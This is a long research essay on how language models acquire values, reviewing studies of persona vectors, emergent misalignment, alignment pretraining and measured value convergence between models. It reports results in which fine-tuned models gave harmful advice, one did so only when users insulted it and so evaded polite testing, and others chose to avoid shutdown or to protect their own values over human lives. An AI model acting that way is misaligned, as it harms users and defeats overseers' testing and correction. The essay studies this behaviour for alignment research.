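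In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these vectors in OLMo 3, an open model with published training snapshots. They could extract a working vector for evil after about 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining, perhaps because it takes more skill.

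Nadaf had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious. Any difference in the model's vectors therefore had to come from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped by 0.513, where chance is about 0.0008. Removing the shared part throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate why training on bad advice affects the model's other answers.

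### What the spread is evidence of

Davidad cited emergent misalignment in support of his view that models have grasped what good is. At the least, it suggests that models group many kinds of bad conduct together. The steering experiments also indicate that what these kinds have in common is compact, since one direction can control so much. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that alignment, unlike intelligence, has no simple core. The representations in these experiments also affect conduct on subjects far from the training data, whereas critics who say that a system will know human values without caring about them tend to picture that knowledge as inert.

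But the model that returns the wallet and the model that keeps the cash can have the same concept of honesty and act in opposite ways, just as the two hospital agents had the same concept of a cure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests this fairly directly. Training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model with an honesty direction they had extracted before this training. Its honesty score rose to 79.4% with one method of steering and 74.6% with another, well above the original 56.3%. So the concept of honesty had survived the training that made the model less honest. Even with steering, more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned.

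Both readings can be right. A learned regularity would explain why a model's behavior changes on so many subjects at once, and training would still determine the direction of the change.

It is less clear that the regularity is badness as such. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features in four open models that could each control misalignment. One feature raised it to 62% in an aligned model. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Misalignment also spreads unevenly. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but didn't make it get more facts wrong. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied between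 questions, and that the model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicted this variation.

Experiments with stories suggest that a model tends to pick up habits from characters whose personality resembles its own. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on short stories about people, with no AI systems in them. In some, a helpful character starts talking about bees whenever somebody says not to do something. In others, a dismissive character talks about crows in the same situation. After training, the Assistant tended to bring up bees in ordinary conversations. When instructions gave the model an unhelpful personality, it was more likely to pick up the habits of unhelpful characters.

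Models seem to have learned how characters like the Assistant behave, and the same kind of inference could lead a model trained on bad car advice to suggest bank robbery. If so, emergent misalignment is evidence that models learn which traits go together in people, or at least in people as writers portray them. Schwartz's circle of values similarly describes which values go together, and neither pattern determines which values a particular person or model holds. The spread of bad behavior from one area to others therefore supports the view that human values are a learnable pattern, but gives much less support to the idea that learning the pattern makes a model good.

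### A thin line between concept and motive

Unlike the hospital agents, language models may not keep a world model separate from a utility function. A model uses the same representation to understand a liar in a novel and to lie itself. Marks and colleagues point to features that are active when a model reads about sycophantic or secretive people. When researchers switch these features on, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or secretive.

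Even the default character may be a position among the personas a model has learned. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction that tracks how far a model behaves as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant end of this direction lies near helpful, professional human types and that the direction exists before post-training. A model's position along it is somewhat unstable, and emotional conversations can move the model away from the Assistant end.

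This gives defenders of learned values a reply to the original objection. If a model can already work out what an honest person would do with the wallet, post-training only has to make the Assistant such a person, rather than build a motive for honesty from nothing. It is misleading to say that this kind of system knows about honesty but lacks a separate ingredient called caring.

But the reply works equally well for the swindler, whose motives are available in the same way. Whether the model cares, in the objection's sense, then depends on which character it plays and in which circumstances. Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows how much the circumstances can matter. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which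 the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. It never gave harmful advice when users were polite, so anyone who tested it only with polite messages would have concluded that it had good values.

It's also uncertain how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network only simulates characters, and all the goals belong to them. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. They give two reasons for leaning towards the first end. The network can already simulate characters, and training tends to reuse existing machinery. But networks that learned board games purely by reinforcement learning acquired goal-directed behaviour without any human examples, so longer post-training could produce goals that belong to no character.

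Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to flip a coin to decide the model's next task. Heads means a probability problem, which the model tends to choose, and tails means planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the base model it came from typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model predicted about a coin. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles how complete their account is. The result does suggest that post-training can change more than what the Assistant says, and that prediction and preference aren't fully separate in these models.

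### When training sets a model's dispositions

Pretraining may not select a character, but it affects which characters are easy to select. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They tested the models on 4,174 questions in which an AI system chooses between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. After ordinary pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set, which is close to chance. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. On questions for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

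Some of the difference survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved systems chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. A model trained on extra documents about misbehaving systems also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a clearer representation of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. If that is right, training a model on more descriptions of misconduct can leave it better behaved, which would be surprising if representing a behaviour made a model more likely to engage in it. Their method did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

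Researchers disagree about how early the intervention has to come. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, those models had a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for models trained with the documents throughout. Minder and colleagues found a much larger advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In 3-billion-parameter models, including reflections from the start lowered the rate of risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than adding them at the end. Models that had them from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the others put learning and creativity first.

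The two teams may have measured different things. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AI systems in situations similar to those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were unlike anything their reflections had targeted. Late training might be enough only when the test resembles the training material. Early training's advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training data was written in the voice of the same persona. Both studies used small models, and it isn't known whether either result holds for the largest ones.

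Post-training can put the same base model on either side of a question that divides people. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 200 survey questions on which most American Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another. They fine-tuned three base models on rewordings of some of these questions and varied the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100%. Among the Llama model's answers that matched either party's, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the training mixture. All the models exaggerated the imbalance in their data when they answered directly. Their opinions also shifted, though less, on questions that the training had not covered.

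How firmly a model keeps such opinions depends on the training method. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the supervised stage of post-training, in which models learn from example answers, largely sets their values. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers usually changes little, because the two answers tend to express similar values. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to remove partisan leanings from models. A second round of example answers, split roughly evenly between the parties, made them neutral. With preference pairs, an even split changed models little, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't restore neutrality with any mixture of answers.

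The opinions can also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues used the partisan Llama models as teachers for smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. The training data contained no explicit questions of opinion, but the students still picked up their teachers' leanings. Two models from different makers could therefore agree about a political question because one was trained on the other's answers about something else.

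## What do measured similarities between models' values show?

Models can come to agree in several ways, one of which is training on another model's answers, and a similarity score measures how much they agree but not why. Mazeika and colleagues, whose scores are the best known, reported that models' utility functions become more alike as the models become more capable.

### Five hundred outcomes

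Their experiment covered 18 open models and five proprietary ones. The 500 outcomes are short statements, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They generally repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models pick the same letter whatever it stands for. Such a model then chooses each outcome half the time, which the researchers count as indifference. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they used an algorithm to concentrate on the pairs whose ranking was still unclear.

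To turn the choices into utilities, the team used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as slightly different on each occasion. The utility of x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit all the recorded choices. The list of 500 means is the model's utility vector.

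More capable models fitted this description better. The team measured capability by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Models with higher scores had firmer preferences, and the largest models' preferences formed cycles (preferring the kayak to the horse, the horse to $10 and $10 to the kayak) less than 1% of the time. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

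The team also trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, to estimate the mean and variance of an outcome's utility while the model read the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so the information needed to predict a choice is present in the model's representation of the outcome. A probe can't show that the model uses this information when it chooses. The team also didn't compare probes between models, so the convergence result is only about choices.

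For that result, they calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of utility vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / √(Σuᵢ² × Σvᵢ²)

The cosine similarity between two models' utility vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to have more similar utilities. When each model was grouped with the four closest to it in MMLU score, utilities varied less within the more capable groups.

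Mazeika and colleagues could not test their guess that shared pretraining data drives the convergence, because every model on their list is a chat model that had been through both pretraining and post-training. Another of their experiments makes post-training a plausible alternative explanation. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If a short round of fine-tuning can change a model's utilities that much, companies with similar post-training could easily move their models' utilities in the same direction.

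### How noise can imitate convergence

Even the upward trend may not be what it seems. Suppose that each measured utility is the model's stable utility plus random error. The errors in two models are unrelated, so they add nothing to what the two vectors have in common, but they do make each vector more variable. This lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

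Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that isn't error. It is also the correlation to expect if someone measures the same model twice. (For utility vectors with an average of zero, cosine similarity and correlation are the same.)

If the utilities of two weak models have a true correlation of 0.8 but a reliability of only 0.5, their observed correlation is 0.4. Two strong models with the same true correlation and a reliability of 0.95 would have an observed correlation of 0.76. Measured similarity would nearly double with capability, even though the strong models agree no more than the weak ones.

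Comparing neighbouring models doesn't protect against this. If every utility vector has a variance of 1, the expected variance between models for a given outcome is one minus their correlation. In the example, this variance falls from 0.6 to 0.24, again with no change in how much the models really agree.

The paper's checks don't rule out this explanation. Its coherence results make the explanation more likely, because the weaker models were less decisive, their preferences were more often circular, and utilities fitted their choices less well. The team tested whether utilities stay stable when the prompt is in another language, contains typing errors, uses different labels or follows long extracts from software logs. The correlations were high, but these tests covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are both fairly capable, so they don't show how reliable the weaker models' utilities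 are.

Researchers could easily correct for this by fitting each model's utilities twice, from separate halves of its answers, to estimate their reliability. They would then divide the observed similarity between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the example, 0.4/0.5 and 0.76/0.95 both come to 0.8, so the trend disappears. This correction restores similarity hidden by noise, unlike null calibration of representation scores, which removes similarity created by chance.

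Unrelated noise can only lower a correlation, so it can't explain why the strong models agree so much. That agreement is real, at least for these questions, but it may be mostly about easy cases. Suppose 80% of the variation in utilities is between broad categories, such as disasters and small gifts, which all models rank alike. Suppose also that within each category, two models' rankings are unrelated. Their overall correlation would still be 0.8. Two models can therefore have a high correlation over a wide range of outcomes and still agree no more than chance on the choices people would find difficult.

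### Changing the setting

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found something like this pattern within single models. They tested five models on 50 outcomes from six domains, including human lives, money and threats to the model itself. They asked each question either on its own or as part of a task to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing.

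The order of all 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. Rankings within domains changed more. Across all the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. The typical move was only 2.5 places out of 50, but some moves reversed rankings that people care about. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video blogs and for none in the other settings.

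Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across settings. Mazeika and colleagues had used the utilities to calculate how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues calculated the ratio of two outcomes' utilities in each setting. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Some of this variation is noise, because the highest of five uncertain estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true ratio is the same in every setting, and a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero.

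A related experiment with better controls had models compare 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, changing the setting made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for rewording the question and 8 of 150 for changing the randomness of the model's word choice.

The settings also moved all five models in the same direction. Relative to its own average, each model favoured countries of the Global South more in video blogs and countries of the Global North more when it got the bare question. Trhlik and colleagues think such effects come from pretraining, where different kinds of writing carry different values. The experiment can't confirm this because the models had all been through post-training too, but the result is what one would expect if models learn the attitudes that go with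 each kind of text. Two models can therefore react alike to a setting without having the same fixed values.

### Changing the form of the question

The format of the question may matter even more than its setting. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes involving their own treatment, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. One format was the forced choice used by Mazeika and colleagues. In two others, Hung offered the model points for accepting an outcome and made the outcome steadily more severe, in numbers or in words, until the model stopped taking the points.

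The forced choices ranked the outcomes quite differently from the other two formats, with correlations of 0.01 for severity in numbers and −0.29 for severity in words. Hung had to write part of the wording for the verbal format himself, and a mistake there could explain the negative correlation. Of the variation between models, 87.6% depended on the format and 12.4% held across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the format-dependent share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. The preference for keeping human oversight was the only one Hung could measure reliably for individual models.

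In Hung's data, an ordering of the outcomes shared across all models and formats accounted for 17.9% of the total variation. Orderings that the models shared within one format but not across formats accounted for another 29.7%. A study with a single format could not separate the two, and on these figures about 62% of the common ordering it found would be specific to that format. These results come from five models, because the other three gave too few usable answers, and outcomes about shutdown and memory are probably more sensitive to wording than outcomes about asteroids. Still, a good deal of any convergence found using only forced choices could be a shared reaction to forced choices.

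### Same base model or same feedback

If post-training determines values, two models built on the same base model can still differ widely in theirs. Hung's study includes Llama 3.1, which Meta post-trained, and Hermes 3, which Nous Research post-trained from the same base weights. Their rankings of the 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's ranking correlated at 0.60 with that of DeepSeek, which shares no weights with it.

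Noise could also produce this result. Only 37.1% of Hermes's answers were usable, and its correlation with every other model was 0.26 or lower. If the reliability of Llama's ranking were 0.9 and that of Hermes's were 0.1, a true correlation of 0.5 between them would be measured as 0.15. Hung accepts that the data can't distinguish a noisy ranking from one that really differs.

There is better evidence for the influence of the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, which score answers during post-training. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every token in the vocabulary. One developer had built two of the reward models with the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest,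 while the one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across 54 such prompts, Llama-based reward models tended to favour words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones tended to favour words about relationships. Small Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any post-training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. It mostly went away when they used more data, around 100,000 comparisons or more, but a similar gap between Qwen and the other two remained. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

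So similar feedback doesn't guarantee similar values, at least in the amounts these experiments used. Nor did the difference shrink with scale. Christian and colleagues compared chat versions of Llama and Gemma with up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size. They scored each word by

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word and q the probability that Llama gives it. If both probabilities double, the score doubles, even though the ratio between them is the same. Some of the growth may therefore come from larger models being more confident, and not from their preferences moving apart. That is the noise problem in reverse, since firmer preferences make both agreement and disagreement easier to see.

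### Where developers' models part ways

Models from different companies differ most when they must choose between two good things, such as love and freedom. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, who generated over 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user needs a punchy paragraph telling a company's board that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6.

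The models diverged widely in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity more often than the others did. Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. Models from the same company also differed on some values, such as business effectiveness.

The researchers designed the requests to be difficult and took the value profiles only from requests that divided the models, so these numbers don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. A Claude model also wrote the scoring scales and did the scoring, and the list of values came from Claude's conversations. But the study covers the kind of choice that a broad list of outcomes can miss, since models that all prefer less poverty to an asteroid strike may still treat the cloud request quite differently.

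Developers' written guidelines seem to explain some of the similarity between models' values. All five of OpenAI's models broke the company's published specification in 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed little, and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to conflicts and gaps in the specification, which the models resolve differently. If they are right, some of the agreement elsewhere comes from clear instructions. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show how much.

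### Before and after post-training

The few comparisons of base and post-trained models suggest that post-training often strengthens tendencies that are already there. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied how repetitive a model's answers are to open-ended requests. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, answers were already very similar after the first stage of post-training, and later stages added little. The team then trained a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, none of which used the metaphors they planned to test. The model still tended to compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor. After they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still used a river 48% of the time. It took five to seven copies of the example to change that.

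People often write about time as a river, though nothing about time itself requires it, and light post-training brought out this regularity without teaching it. Fortier and colleagues measured how similar one model's answers were to each other, not whether different models agree, so their results don't show whether values behave the same way. *The One-Word Census* (2026) comes closer to measuring agreement between models by comparing one-word answers from 105 of them. It counts exact matches, which avoids the false positives of looser similarity measures, and finds that models from different families converge.

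Results on moral content are less uniform. Yu and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training changed existing moral directions selectively, and differently in each family. *Whose Norms?* (2026) also finds that the shift depends on the family. Llama and Qwen moved more than others towards accommodating a person's stated preference. If all post-training pushed values the same way, these shifts should be more alike.

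Post-training can still turn weak tendencies into agreement. Liu and colleagues found that their models exaggerated the majority view in their data. If other models do the same, two companies whose data lean only slightly towards the same answer could end up with models that nearly always give it. When Liu and colleagues let the models reason first, the answers nearly matched the proportions in the data, but a forced choice between two letters doesn't allow that reasoning.

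Another result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are simply converging on what people think. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models pick out of 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056 for agreement with each other, and two from 2026 scored 0.178, while two readers score only about 0.04. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but it stopped at about the level of agreement between two readers.

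Suppose the score behaves like a correlation and each recent model is a noisy estimate of the taste that readers share. A model's reliability would be 0.178 and a single reader's 0.04, so by the formula for noise, a model and a reader should agree at √(0.178 × 0.04), or about 0.08. That is twice the agreement between two readers, but no model agreed with readers detectably better than another reader did. Much of what the models share is apparently not the readers' common taste. Highlighting is a mild sort of evaluation, and the readers all used one platform, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between models as a refined version of human judgment.

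### What each explanation predicts

Any real agreement between models' values has three main possible explanations: the structure of the world favours certain values, human text contains a regularity that good predictors learn, or companies post-train their models in similar ways. Experiments that change one stage of training at a time could help distinguish between these explanations.

| Experiment | Structure of the world | Regularity in human text | Similar post-training |
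|---|---|---|---|
| Compare base models of increasing ability | Values converge, even with different text | Values converge if the text contains similar evaluations | Little convergence before post-training |
| Keep the facts in the text and reverse the evaluations | Values stay much the same | Values reverse | Values differ little after identical post-training |
| Keep the text and reverse the post-training | Differences shrink as models become more capable | Values partly resist the change | Values reverse |

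None of the existing studies fits neatly into one of these rows. Llama and Gemma learned from different text, but the companies' datasets surely differ in facts as well as evaluations, and the networks also differ in design. Chat models from different companies differ at every stage.

*Teach reality, not ethics* (Northen and Wang, 2026) comes closer to the second row, though its experiment changes the facts in the training data and tries to leave evaluations out. Five open models received extra pretraining on documents, based on real research papers, about how people and AI systems depend on living ecosystems. The models then had to make decisions under growing pressure, up to the threat of being shut down. One Llama model's harmful choices fell from 70 out of 300 to none. A control text of the same length and style, but without the ecology, did not improve a smaller model.

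This result could occur without any change in final goals, so it doesn't establish that values follow from facts. An agent that already wants to keep running will protect forests once it believes that it depends on them, just as both hospital agents wanted the same diagnostic test. The documents also weren't neutral, because Northen and Wang selected cases for their implications and removed any that presented human deprivation as good. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model still chose harmful options in 64% of the scenarios at the two highest levels of pressure.

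### A test that would separate them

A better test would start with an issue on which people can differ even when they agree on the facts, such as whether relatives may read a dead person's private letters. Researchers would prepare two sets of texts describing the same deaths, letters, family quarrels and court cases. Both sets would also report that some people approve of reading the letters and others don't. In one set, most of the narrators and advice columnists would approve, and in the other, most would disapprove.

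The researchers would train models from scratch on each version, in several sizes and from several random starting points. Some copies would have no post-training. Others would learn from feedback that favours reading the letters, feedback that favours leaving them alone, or feedback on an unrelated subject. The unrelated feedback is included because even unrelated training can change how much of a model's earlier values remain. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a Llama model with added training on compassion scored 32 percentage points higher on a test of concern for animals when its post-training used code than when it used general helpfulness data.

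Each measured utility would then be a sum:

utility = common part + effect of text + effect of post-training + interaction + noise

If facts about the world support one answer, more capable models should have more of their values in common, and the text they were trained on should matter less. If models learn a regularity in text, the training text should matter more as capability grows, because better predictors capture the narrators' attitudes more exactly. If post-training is responsible, it should have the largest effect, and models given the same feedback should agree whatever text they were trained on.

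The questions would have to state the consequences, for example that the letters contain nothing that could hurt anybody, so that researchers don't mistake different expectations for different values. Researchers would also need to ask the questions in several formats and settings, and repeat the measurements to estimate the noise. Results from small models might not be decisive, because defenders of the first explanation could say that convergence begins only at higher levels of ability.

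Even a large version of this test would leave some doubt about what the models' values have in common. Both bodies of text would still contain thousands of other judgments about privacy, grief and respect for the dead, and a model could work out an answer from those. Researchers could reverse more of these judgments, but people act on what they value, so the events in the text would soon have to change too. If every narrator approved of murder, for example, the text would have to describe different laws and funerals, and a smaller population. The test therefore works best when little else depends on a value, so it is least useful for the values that nearly every society shares.
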